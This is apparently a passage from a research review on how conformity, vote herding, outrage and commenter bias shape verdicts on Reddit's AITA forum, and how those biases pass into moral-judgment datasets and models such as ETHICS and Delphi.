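Among participants who saw only the split, 27.3% of those in the minority weakened, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. In a regression that adjusted for initial confidence, the odds of weakening rose by a factor of about 1.6 for every 10 extra percentage points of disagreement. Participants chose their own first verdicts and were not randomly assigned to the minority, so part of the gap could exist because people with unusual verdicts are easier to sway.

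The effect on a label would be modest. Suppose 100 people are split 60 to 40 in favour of NTA, and all of them see the split once. At these rates, about 11 judgments in the minority and about 5 in the majority would weaken. If every weakened judgment were a reversed verdict, the new split would be 66 to 34. If only the minority's weakened judgments were reversals, it would be 71 to 29. Both figures are probably too high, because many of the weakened judgments may involve only a loss of confidence, which doesn't change a verdict code. In the earlier invented example, silence alone turned the same 60–40 split into 86% agreement. But small shifts could accumulate over a thread, because each new comment changes the split that later readers see.

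Other people's confidence mattered too. When participants saw only how certain each side sounded, 18.5% weakened if their own side sounded less certain than the other, and 5.3% if it sounded at least as certain. Once they could also see how opinion was split, weakening was still clearly associated with their own side's certainty, but no longer with their opponents'. Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help a minority resist the majority, but their direct comparison offers little support for this. When both signals were visible, 18.1% of minority participants weakened if their side was at least as certain, and 20.3% if it was less certain, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

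These participants answered in private and gained nothing by agreeing with AITA, so a wish for approval probably doesn't explain their shifts. Many seem to have taken disagreement as a reason to reconsider, which can be sensible. One wrote that a nearly even split left them a little uncertain, while another wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." The study therefore shows that herding can happen without a reputation incentive, and this herding is still a problem for labels based on comment counts.

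The effect on a real thread may also be larger or smaller than in the study. Chen and colleagues chose divided posts, and in 105 of the 135, the smaller side had at least 30% of the verdicts. On more lopsided posts, fewer people would be in the minority. Participants also committed to a verdict before they saw the split, whereas an AITA reader can scroll through the comments first and may never form an independent view to defend.

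Knowing that others condemn an act can also make people angrier about it. Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, gave 102 students six stories about norm violations, drawn from a larger set that included wearing everyday clothes to a wedding and downloading films without paying. For some stories, the researchers told the students that the vast majority of earlier participants had thought the act extremely bad. For others, they said most had thought it not terribly bad. They also explicitly told the students not to conform.

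The students reported more outrage when others had condemned the act, but the effect was small. Information about others' reactions accounted for about 2% of the variation in outrage, while the difference between the milder and more serious stories accounted for about 33%. Disgust and empathy did not change significantly. The students became slightly more willing to fine the wrongdoer, but no less willing to point out that the wrongdoer had dropped a wallet.

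Konishi and colleagues also asked 687 people in Japan about wrongdoing they had witnessed in real life. Those who thought more people would condemn it were more outraged (*r* = 0.27). This correlation is weaker evidence than the experiment, since angry people may assume that everyone else is angry.

### Votes that follow votes

A reader who upvotes a comment can usually see its score. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether that score affects the vote. In a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, they gave some of 101,281 comments a false upvote or downvote at random and then watched how real users voted.

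The next person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it. This increase is relative, so if 5 viewers in 100 would normally have upvoted the comment, the false vote would raise that to between 6 and 7. The advantage lasted, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Since the researchers picked the comments at random, differences in comment quality can't explain the result. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but more users responded with upvotes, which cancelled the effect on ratings.

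For a vote-weighted label, inflation of this size matters mostly near a threshold. Suppose that without herding, the NTA comments on a post would get 940 votes and the YTA comments 60. The post would narrowly fail the ETHICS filter with 94% agreement. If herding adds 25% to the NTA votes and nothing to the YTA votes, the totals become 1,175 and 60, and the post passes with 95.1%. If both totals grow by the same proportion, the percentages don't change. A top-comment label depends more on luck, because one early vote could decide which of two leading comments wins, and those comments may give opposite verdicts.

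Herding among voters gives a further advantage to comments that get ahead early, including any that did so because their writers knew what the crowd would like. It isn't a reputation effect in itself, since votes are anonymous. Muchnik and colleagues also found that the false votes changed some users' opinions and led more users to vote, which can change a score even if nobody is persuaded of anything.

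### What likes teach people to write

Votes can also affect what people write next. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, distinguish two ways this could happen. People may repeat whatever earned them likes (reinforcement learning), or copy what others around them do, even before anyone has rewarded them for it (norm learning).

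For the first two studies, Brady and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Some had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault, and the others about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage. They then tested whether users expressed more outrage the day after their outrage earned more likes and shares. The analysis adjusted for how much users tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed over the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received.

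When the feedback a user received for outrage doubled, say from 5 likes and shares to 10, the user expressed only 2–3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up over time. But in their data the effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, as one would expect if they had already learned what their followers like, so it may not keep adding up. For the same reason, the estimate could be too low for newcomers.

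Brady and colleagues found evidence for norm learning: users with more ideologically extreme contacts expressed more outrage, even after adjustment for the users' own ideology. These users also responded less to likes, perhaps because they had already learned from others' behaviour what was normal. But people who enjoy outrage may seek out extreme contacts, and researchers can't distinguish this from learning using the tweets alone.

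Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each, using a simulated version of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Nine of the tweets expressed outrage in one group, and none did in the other. Participants then spent 30 rounds choosing between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to "post", with an incentive to collect as many likes as they could.

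On the first choice, before receiving any likes, participants who had seen an outraged network favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while those who had seen a neutral network favoured the neutral tweet by less than 2 to 1. When outrage earned more likes, both groups chose outraged tweets more often as the rounds went on, though the group that had seen the outraged network learned less from the likes. In the second experiment, the neutral group received more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead.

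Participants learned to post whatever the audience rewarded, including calm tweets, so likes don't automatically produce outrage. The experiments show that people can pick up an audience's taste quickly, mostly by looking around first. They can't show that people want to please their audience, because collecting likes was the task. Participants also posted tweets written by strangers, so they didn't have to say anything they disbelieved.

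### Whether audiences reward outrage

Likes can teach people to express outrage only if audiences tend to like outraged posts. The main evidence that they do comes from research on "moral contagion", the tendency of messages with more moral-emotional words (such as "kill" or "compassion") to spread further. In 2017, Brady and colleagues reported that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet about gun control, same-sex marriage or climate change was associated with about 20% more retweets.

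Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result in the original data and then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. The basic analysis found moral contagion in only two of them. For those two, Burton and colleagues could also adjust for the factors used in the original study, such as the number of followers, and the effect then remained in only one.

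They also tested a deliberately absurd alternative, "XYZ contagion", in which the letters X, Y and Z make a tweet spread. By the same statistical standard, this theory held in four of the six collections. In five of the six, counting those letters predicted retweets better than counting moral-emotional words did. Large collections of social media data contain many accidental correlations, and a method that confirms XYZ contagion can't be trusted to confirm moral contagion.

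Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) have since answered part of this objection in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the original study with 849,266 observations, using an analysis they had specified in advance, and found that sharing increased by about 15% per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations in total, and found an increase of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). So the correlation is real on average, though smaller than the first estimate. More correlations of this kind can't show whether the words *cause* the sharing, because some events may make people both use strong words and share what they read.

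The effect also depends on the topic. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025), a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals. When the topic was how institutions govern, the effect weakened and sometimes reversed. Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than verified and institutional accounts did.

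Readers may also misjudge how angry other people are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people who had just posted political tweets how outraged they felt, then asked others to judge that outrage from the tweets. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the posters reported. According to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023), the research involved 333 posters and 650 observers, and the observers did not overestimate happiness in the same way. In follow-up experiments, people who overestimated individuals' outrage also overestimated the group's and came to think of hostility as more normal in the group.

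Some authors may have understated their anger to the researchers, which would exaggerate the gap. If the gap is real, though, it could reinforce norm learning, because newcomers would copy a level of anger that few people feel. AITA's verdict codes limit the damage, because a reader who mistakes a mild YTA for a furious one is still unlikely to mistake it for NTA.

### Who admits to grandstanding

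In *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019) tried to measure directly whether people want to look good, which none of these studies had done. The team, which also included Tosi, turned the philosophical account into a questionnaire of ten statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six statements are about prestige, such as hoping that one's moral or political beliefs will inspire others. The other four are about dominance, such as sharing one's beliefs to make opponents feel ashamed.

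People admit to the prestige motive far more readily than to the dominance motive. In a sample of 2,000 people matched to the US population, the average score was 4.6 for prestige and 2.5 for dominance. Across four samples, people with higher scores on either motive reported more conflict over moral and political issues, such as lost friends and fights on social media. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 for prestige and from 0.34 to 0.63 for dominance.

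Grubbs and colleagues also followed 296 people for a month. Those who scored high on dominance later reported more conflict, even after the researchers adjusted for personality and earlier conflict. Prestige scores did not predict conflict in that analysis, but they did predict growing closer to a friend over moral or political issues. Prestige, the more common motive for grandstanding, may therefore be fairly harmless socially.

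These surveys are weak evidence about distorted verdicts. The questionnaire covers people's motives in general and doesn't record anything they said in public. People who grandstand may not know it or may not want to admit it. Agreeing with some of the statements may not indicate a wish for status, since a person who wants to be on the right side of history might just want to be right. The surveys make it plausible that some people seek status when they discuss morality, but they don't estimate how many would have reached a different verdict without that motive.

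### From political tweets to family quarrels

Chen and colleagues' findings are the easiest to apply to AITA, because their participants read real AITA stories. The seriousness of the conflict made no consistent difference to how many people's judgments weakened. Judgments weakened more often for dilemmas about family than for those about friends, but this difference may be due to chance, because it comes from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons.

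The research on outrage is harder to apply to AITA. Someone who tweets angrily about a Supreme Court nominee is writing for followers, many of whom are on the same side, and the anger shows loyalty. AITA commenters write for strangers about personal disputes, such as whether someone's sister may bring a new boyfriend to dinner, on which there is no party line. Outrage should therefore earn less approval there. The study of Chinese social media suggests it should earn more, because AITA threads are about blaming individuals and the commenters are ordinary users. These studies don't show which tendency is stronger.

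People may also be easier to influence about a stranger's family quarrel than about politics, because few have a settled view beforehand and changing their mind doesn't betray anyone. If so, relying on the political research could lead us to overestimate how much AITA rewards anger and underestimate how easily its commenters follow each other.

Pseudonyms probably weaken concern for reputation, but how much is unclear. Some indirect evidence comes from research on moral licensing, people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 results from more than 20,000 participants and found a medium-sized effect when others were observing. They think this may explain why online studies of licensing sometimes fail to replicate. But an anonymous participant in an online survey has less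 of an audience than an AITA commenter.

The 25% figure for herding among votes has a similar problem. On the news site, herding appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT, fun or general news. Nobody had predicted this pattern, and Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether it had to do with how subjective or emotional the topics were. If it did, comments on family quarrels would presumably be prone to herding too. Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research suggested that users may have corrected false downvotes because the site was generally friendly. Readers who enjoy condemning people might be less inclined to correct them.

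In sacrificial dilemmas, refusing to kill looks warm to almost everyone. On AITA, NTA is kind to the poster, but YTA can be kind to the person the poster hurt, so a commenter who wants to seem warm could choose either. Rom and Conway's findings support the idea that people adapt their public verdicts, but they don't predict a lean towards NTA or YTA across the whole forum.

Most of these experiments also required everyone to answer. Chen and colleagues' participants had to judge both dilemmas, the Korean students had to respond to all 50, and the users of the simulated Twitter had to post one tweet in every round. On AITA, someone who disagrees with the thread can leave without commenting. Users in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment could also stay silent, and the false votes changed both how many people took part and what they thought. To measure how many dissenting verdicts are never posted,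 an experimenter would have to record people's private judgments, show them a thread, and let them choose whether to comment.

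## What the forum's own votes and comments show

People who comment on AITA choose to do so, unlike the participants in most of those experiments. The forum keeps a public record of their verdicts but has no record of what they privately thought, so a pattern that looks like a wish for approval usually has other possible explanations.

### How often commenters blame someone

For part of their dataset, Lourie and colleagues published how often commenters gave each verdict. The figures cover 52,433 judgments on 2,500 stories:

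| Verdict | Who is in the wrong | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | the other party | 54.4% |
| YTA | the poster | 29.8% |
| NAH | no one | 8.9% |
| ESH | everyone | 4.8% |
| INFO | undecided | 2.1% |

About 89% of the judgments blame somebody. Correcting for the comments that pattern matching missed or misread lowers this only to about 88%. The meaning of NTA matters more, since some commenters use it just to say that the poster did nothing wrong. If a quarter of the commenters who write NTA mean only that, about 75% of the judgments blame somebody.

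Commenters clear the poster in 63% of judgments, but that doesn't make the forum lenient, because they usually blame someone else instead. NTA verdicts, which fault the other party, outnumber NAH verdicts, which fault no one, by six to one. Counting ESH verdicts against both sides, commenters fault the other party in 59% of judgments and the poster in 35%. The other party hasn't told their side and may not know the thread exists.

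Larger collections show a similar balance. Chen and colleagues found that 36% of more than 7 million verdicts up to April 2020 went against the poster and 59% were in the poster's favour. Most of the rest were requests for more information.

The rarity of NAH and INFO fits the theory that condemning wrongdoers earns trust. NTA also lets a commenter comfort the poster. But NAH might be just as rare in private judgments, because people post on AITA about conflicts in which somebody already feels wronged. To test this, researchers would need private judgments from people who can choose between NTA and NAH. Chen and colleagues' participants did not have that choice.

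### What earns approval

Two studies from 2026 examined what kinds of writing earn approval online, though neither used AITA. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities on subjects such as legal advice, personal finance and politics. They tested whether computer programs could distinguish comments with scores in the top 5% of their community from those in the bottom 70%.

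If a program had to identify the higher-scoring of two comments, one with a high score and one with a low score, always choosing the less toxic comment would be right 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The best programs, each trained on a single community, would be right 74% of the time. Features of language that predicted approval in one type of community predicted the opposite in another, so we can't infer from these results which features AITA readers like.

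Goyal and colleagues also read 150 comments that a language model had misjudged. The model often classed short, witty or casually profane comments as low effort when the community had rated them highly. If AITA readers have similar tastes, some of the votes behind a moral label reward a comment's humor rather than its verdict. Votes may also depend on more than wording, which would help explain the programs' modest success. Goyal and colleagues mention visibility, timing and bandwagon effects.

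In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained models to predict likes and shares from the text of posts on X, Bluesky and Mastodon, after adjusting for the author's follower count and the time of posting. Törnberg then checked which features went with higher predictions. On all three platforms, posts with personal stories, warmth and respect had higher predicted likes. But among X posts without links, insults and attacks on people's identity went with more predicted shares, and respect and nuance with fewer.

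Measures based on lists of moral words were neither a dominant predictor nor a consistently positive one, so moral vocabulary mattered less than research on moral contagion might suggest. This doesn't refute the average increase of 12% per moral-emotional word that Brady and colleagues found, because Törnberg used different word measures and included posts on any subject. On X, predicted likes rose with toxicity up to a fairly mild level and then fell.

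It's hard to know which of these patterns applies to AITA, because a Reddit upvote works as both a like and a share, expressing approval and moving the comment up the page. If AITA votes follow the pattern for likes, a commenter who tells the poster "my sister did exactly the same to me" should get more upvotes. This warmth probably goes with NTA more often than with YTA, so votes could favour NTA even if every commenter was sincere and readers had no strong view about who was in the wrong. Researchers could check this by comparing equally warm YTA and NTA comments posted at about the same time in the same thread.

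### Why votes look more unanimous than comments

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for counting comments instead of votes. The first is that Reddit provides only a comment's vote total at the time of collection, so another team can't reproduce the numbers later. The second is that votes tend to skew heavily towards the majority or official verdict because of "social cascading effects", meaning that voters follow earlier voters. They don't measure the skew, but Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with false upvotes makes the explanation plausible.

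However, votes would lean towards the majority even if nobody followed anybody. Suppose that a share *p* of readers favours NTA, that the commenters are a fair sample of the readers, and that all readers upvote every comment they agree with. NTA then has a share *p* of the comments, and each of those comments gets an upvote from a share *p* of the readers. The majority benefits twice, and NTA's share of all votes is

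*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

| Readers who favour NTA | NTA share of comments | NTA share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

Under these assumptions, a post needs only about 81% agreement among readers to pass the 95% filter in ETHICS. Downvotes exaggerate agreement further. If readers also downvote every comment they disagree with, a 60–40 split in favor of NTA gives every YTA comment a negative score. ETHICS counts negative totals as zero, so the dataset would record 100% agreement on NTA.

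Real users don't read every comment, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, a vote total that is more lopsided than the comments is weak evidence of herding, and even weaker evidence of a wish for approval. Stronger evidence would come from the order in which votes arrived, or from an experiment like the one by Muchnik and colleagues.

### How sure each side sounds

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to rate how certain each comment in their threads sounded, after checking its ratings against those of human experts. In threads where fewer than about 30% of commenters disagreed with the majority, the majority usually sounded more certain than the dissenters. In more evenly divided threads, either side could sound more certain. In one such thread, the poster had called a friend fat after the friend called her a twig. A majority of 54% blamed the poster, but only 39% of their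 comments sounded certain, compared with 90% of the dissenters' comments.

Dissenters in lopsided threads may hedge because they expect downvotes, or because they are less sure, perhaps after seeing that most people disagree. The model was also instructed to count strongly emotional words such as "WTF" as a sign of certainty, so some of what it recorded as confidence could be indignation. Only 30 of the 135 threads had a minority below 30%, so the pattern in lopsided threads is based on few cases.

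Like outrage, hedging doesn't change a verdict code, so it affects a label directly only if readers vote differently on hedged comments.

### Who comments, and whose side they take

AITA commenters aren't a cross-section of the public, which alone could make their verdicts unusual. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) traced 2.4 million users of the forum between 2014 and 2022. About 70% only commented, 21% only posted, and 9% did both.

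Posters often state their age and gender, as in "F29" for a 29-year-old woman. Hou and colleagues used these details to identify posters who later commented on other users' posts. Women wrote 81% of the comments in the final analysis, and the median commenter age was 26. These proportions may not hold for the whole forum, because the analysis couldn't include people who never post or who post without giving these details. But if they are roughly right, a model trained on AITA labels learns mostly from young women, whether or not those women care about karma.

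The analysis also excluded anyone with more than 100 comments, which is a sensible way to focus on ordinary users but removes many of the people with the most reputation to protect. The forum awards the title "Supreme Court Just-ass" for 100 top-voted comments, so anyone who had earned it was almost certainly excluded.

Hou and colleagues tested whether commenters favour posters who resemble them, adjusting for the gender and age of both people and for the post's topic, length and score. Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 3.8). The difference rose to 5.4 points when the poster was in conflict with someone of the other gender and disappeared when poster and opponent were of the same gender, as one would expect if commenters side with the person more like them.

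Similarity in age had a smaller effect. Reducing the ratio between the commenter's and poster's ages by a factor of 1.5, for instance from 30 and 20 to the same age, made a favourable verdict about 1 point more likely. The effect was stronger among younger commenters. Among older ones, shared age had little effect on the verdict but a larger effect on how much sympathy the comment expressed.

The gender effect probably doesn't come from a wish for approval. Commenters usually don't mention their gender, and Hou and colleagues had to find it in other posts, so most readers wouldn't know that a woman was siding with a woman. More likely, people find it easier to understand someone like themselves, and that would be true in private too. In that case, the bias is part of the commenter's private judgment, and collecting verdicts privately wouldn't remove it.

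The effect on a typical label is small. In this sample, women wrote about 82% of the comments on women's posts, while men wrote only about 20% of those on men's posts. Multiplying that difference of about 62 points by the 3.2-point effect gives women an advantage of about 2 percentage points. In conflicts between a man and a woman, the advantage would be about 3.4 points. That could flip a nearly even thread, but not one split 70–30.

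Other research on gender gives mixed results. A causal analysis by Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2025), cited by Hou and colleagues, found that gender does not bias AITA judgments. An earlier study by Candia and colleagues (2022), summarised by Chen and colleagues, found that male and older posters were more likely to receive negative judgments. The results may differ because men and women post about different conflicts, so a simple comparison reflects what posters did as well as who they are. A sympathy effect could also exist even if the forum as a whole shows almost no gender bias, since an advantage of 2 points would be hard to detect and other differences could cancel it.

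A post's topic seems to matter more. After the same adjustments, commenters were 5.6 points less likely to clear someone in a post about romance than in one about strangers or society at large.

### One narrator

Only one party to the conflict tells the story, which could explain much of the lean towards NTA. The man who told his sister not to bring her boyfriend can choose whether to mention that he once brought an uninvited guest. If he leaves it out, commenters may clear him, and someone judging the same post in private probably would too.

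Posters also have a reputation incentive. Someone who wants strangers' support can choose details that make the other person look bad. The commenters' verdict may still be an honest response to what they read. A model trained on such posts could learn labels that fit the biased accounts, but judge wrongly if someone uses it to decide what should happen between two real people.

A writer who wants attention can invent a post about a cruel mother-in-law and a patient narrator, and readers will mostly agree about who is to blame. Readers may judge the story sincerely, but stories with obvious villains would raise both the rate of blame and the level of agreement. A filter that keeps only posts with near-unanimous verdicts would select such stories more often than ambiguous real ones.

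Posts written by AI can't account for the blame rates given here. The threads in Scruples end in April 2019 and the 7 million verdicts in April 2020, well before chatbots that could write convincing posts became widely available in late 2022. People could still have made up some of the posts in both collections. Datasets built from more recent threads could contain many posts made up by people and many written by AI.

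Deleted comments can also distort the count of verdicts. Moderators can remove comments that break the rules, and commenters can delete their own after a run of downvotes. Researchers who collect the thread later miss the verdict in both cases. If dissenters delete their comments more often than others do, the surviving comments overstate the size of the majority. Moderation could also push the count towards NTA if moderators remove insulting comments and YTA comments are more often insulting, but that would not be a reputation effect. Separating the two effects would require a copy of each comment from before its deletion and a record of who removed it.

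### The same posts judged in private

People who judge the posts privately read the same one-sided or invented stories as the commenters, so the narrator's influence can't explain differences between their verdicts and the forum's. Chen and colleagues' study of how people change their minds includes most of the data needed for a rough comparison. Participants gave a first verdict before seeing any information about how others had judged, and for two of the four experimental groups, the appendix reports how many of these verdicts matched the forum's majority.

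| Who judged | With the forum's majority | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| AITA commenters, average of 135 posts | 66% | 34% |
| Participants later shown the split | 633 (59%) | 439 (41%) |
| Participants later shown the split and each side's certainty | 608 (56%) | 476 (44%) |

The private judges were more divided than the commenters. Across the two groups, 42% of the private verdicts went against the forum's majority, compared with 34% of the forum's own comments.

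Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since random variation in 2,156 answers would shift the figure by only about 2 points either way. Some of the difference could arise because the comments themselves determine which side counts as the majority. If opinion is exactly even, one side will still come out slightly ahead by luck, and new judges won't reproduce its lead. On a post with the median number of verdicts, 215, this would create a gap of about 3 points if opinion was exactly even and almost none if it was split 60–40. Across all 135 posts, it should explain only a small part of the difference.

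Careless answers would also make the private verdicts look more divided, because people who click at random split evenly. But about half of the participants would have had to answer at random to produce the whole gap. That is unlikely, since 98% of them passed all three attention checks, and only 3% of the control group, which saw nothing about other people's views, changed their verdict when asked again.

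Differences between the participants and the commenters are a more serious problem. Half of the participants were men, their mean age was 39, and nearly a quarter lived in South Africa. If Hou and colleagues' sample is a guide, the commenters were mostly young women. Favouring one's own gender would explain only about 1 point of the gap, but the groups may differ in many other ways. The participants also gave their verdicts at least five years after the posts went up, and some norms may have changed by then.

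The tasks also differed, because participants had to decide whether the poster was at fault, while a commenter who found the case unclear could ask for more information or leave. If people with doubts tend not to comment, the thread will show more agreement than exists among its readers, even if none of them cares about approval.

So the 8-point gap could reflect silence from people who feared disapproval, conformity among those who commented, and several things unrelated to reputation. If reputation explained the whole gap, about three in ten people in the minority would have stayed silent, assuming that everyone in the majority commented and nobody misreported their view. If instead nobody stayed silent, about one in five people in the minority would have misreported their view. Either would be a real distortion, but much smaller than the one in the earlier invented example of silent dissenters.

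The gap could be larger on other posts. Chen and colleagues drew their posts from the busiest tenth of a large collection and deliberately chose many on which commenters disagreed, so a thread that conformity had already made nearly unanimous had little chance of being selected. The comparison therefore reveals least about near-unanimous posts. Hidden disagreement would matter most there, because ETHICS takes its long scenarios only from posts with near-unanimous votes.

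It also doesn't show whether the forum is kinder or harsher to posters than private judges are, because the appendix groups verdicts by whether they matched the majority, and on some posts the majority blamed the poster. The full data has about 32 first verdicts per post across all four groups. That could be enough for a reasonable estimate of the average difference, but too few to correct the label of any single post.

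A randomised comparison of public and private verdicts would avoid these problems if it recruited AITA's own users, used new posts, including some that look one-sided, and offered all five verdicts. It would need three groups: people who judge alone, people who read the thread and then answer privately, and people who read the thread and either comment from their own accounts or stay silent. A difference between the first two groups would show the influence of other commenters' views. Any further difference in the public verdicts would be due to the audience or to the freedom to stay silent. Asking everyone in the third group for a private verdict afterwards would help separate these two causes by showing what the silent readers thought.

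A study would need roughly 600 judgments in each group to detect a difference of 8 points, and somewhat more because people judging the same post tend to agree. If the audience accounted for only 2 of the 8 points, the study would need about 9,000 in each group.

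## Models trained on forum verdicts and votes

Suppose a study found that public AITA verdicts lean 8 points further towards the majority than private ones. A model trained on the public verdicts would probably learn much of that lean.

### Why a model reproduces its labels

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on labels, is the average of −log *p* over all the labels in the data. Take a kind of post on which a share *q* of the labels are NTA and the rest are YTA, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives to NTA. The average loss is

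*L*(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

Its slope is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. The best-fitting model therefore outputs the share of NTA labels in the data, whether or not those labels match what the commenters privately thought.

In the earlier invented example, 60 of 100 readers privately favoured NTA, but so many dissenters stayed silent that 86% of the comments favoured it. On those comments, a model that outputs 0.60 has an average loss of 0.57, while a model that outputs 0.86 has a loss of 0.40. So if a model began with an accurate estimate of private opinion, training on those comments would make the estimate worse.

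More data doesn't fix this. Increasing the sample from 100 independent comments to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the NTA share from about 3.5 percentage points to about 0.35, but both samples centre on 86%, so the larger one only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem either, because researchers usually test a model on posts held back from the same dataset, where a prediction of 0.86 also scores better than one of 0.60.

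Some distortions average out, because a model can learn a distortion only if the text of the post predicts it. Suppose that in 10 of 100 similar threads, the first few commenters happen to think YTA and discourage the NTA majority from commenting, so only 27% of the comments are NTA. In the other 90 threads, 86% are. The model is given only the posts, which don't reveal who commented first, so its best output is the average, about 80%. The 10 unusual threads therefore offset some of the exaggeration in the other 90. But pressure to agree with the majority is largely predictable, since the story usually indicates which side most readers will take.

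Training only on the winning verdict makes the exaggeration worse. NTA wins 90 of those 100 threads, so the best output rises to 0.90.

Real models don't fit their labels perfectly. They are first trained on general text that already contains plenty of moral opinion, and researchers often stop training early to avoid memorisation. The calculation shows which way training pushes a model, but the model may move only part of the way.

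### Contested posts with certain labels

The 95% filter in ETHICS can also make a model overconfident. In the invented example, silence and lopsided votes turned a 60–40 split of private opinion into 96% agreement, so the post passes the filter and enters the dataset with a target of 1 for "not wrong". A model that outputs 0.60 for the post, matching private opinion, gets a loss of 0.51, while one that outputs 0.99 gets a loss of 0.01, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

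Such posts could make up much of the dataset even if herding rarely pushes a contested post over the threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are clear to almost everyone and 900 are contested. If all the clear posts and one in ten of the contested posts pass the filter, the dataset has 190 posts, of which 90, or 47%, are contested. These numbers are invented, but the point holds whenever contested posts greatly outnumber clear ones. Someone who checked the labels against majority opinion might find no mistakes, because the majority favours the recorded verdict in every case.

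The filter also removes the posts on which the votes were divided, so a model trained on ETHICS has only 0 and 1 as targets. To test whether their models could still tell contested posts from clear ones, Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 AITA posts with votes split between 40–60 and 60–40, and checked whether the models were less certain about these than about the ordinary test posts. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen contested post gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing gives 50%.

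| Model | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, hard test | Telling contested from clear (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 58% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 69% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 56% |

The accuracy figures cover all the commonsense scenarios, including the short ones written by paid workers. The hard test consists of examples that were most difficult for two smaller models.

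The AUROC results are weak evidence that many "clear" posts were really contested, because a model trained only on targets of 0 and 1 is unlikely to produce intermediate outputs even if every label is right. To find out whether the posts were contested, researchers would need private judgments on a sample of those that passed the filter.

The classifiers also reacted to details that shouldn't matter. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a smaller model, BERT-base, put the probability of clear wrongdoing at 37% when the narrator "advised" a woman to be sterilised to improve the gene pool, and at 63% when the narrator "commanded" her. In another version of the sentence, changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%, which the researchers couldn't explain. Sensitivity to wording is a particular weakness in a model that judges AITA posts, because the narrator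 chooses the words.

These models date from 2020 and are far weaker than current ones. Better language skills should reduce errors like the one with the names, but they wouldn't correct the training target.

### Delphi and its annotators

Delphi is the best-known model trained on crowd moral judgments. Its first paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), reported 92.1% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, the leading general language model of the time. In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matched the labels of paid workers on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training, while GPT-4 matched them on 79.5%.

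Jiang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that general models need explicit moral teaching. Some of the gap probably comes from familiarity with the test, since Delphi had trained on up to 1.7 million examples of the same kind, and GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% once its prompt included examples. A model can lose points for an answer that the workers would have phrased or classified differently.

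Delphi's results also show that adding large amounts of data helps little once a model has learned the general pattern. With only 0.1% of the training examples, it reached 86.9% accuracy. The full set raised this to 93.2%, so a thousandfold increase in data removed only about half of the remaining errors. These gains could not have come from correcting mistakes the workers shared, because the same kind of workers supplied the test answers.

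The public found other failures within days of Delphi's release in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how visitors got the website to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal judgments. Delphi also judged that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful. The developers added a disclaimer, then a form with three boxes to tick, and updated the software to block racist and sexist answers. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also had trouble with potentially illegal acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

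Forum votes can account for few of these failures, because they determined the labels of only about 0.6% of Delphi's training items. Almost all the other items come from paid workers, who had no audience to impress.

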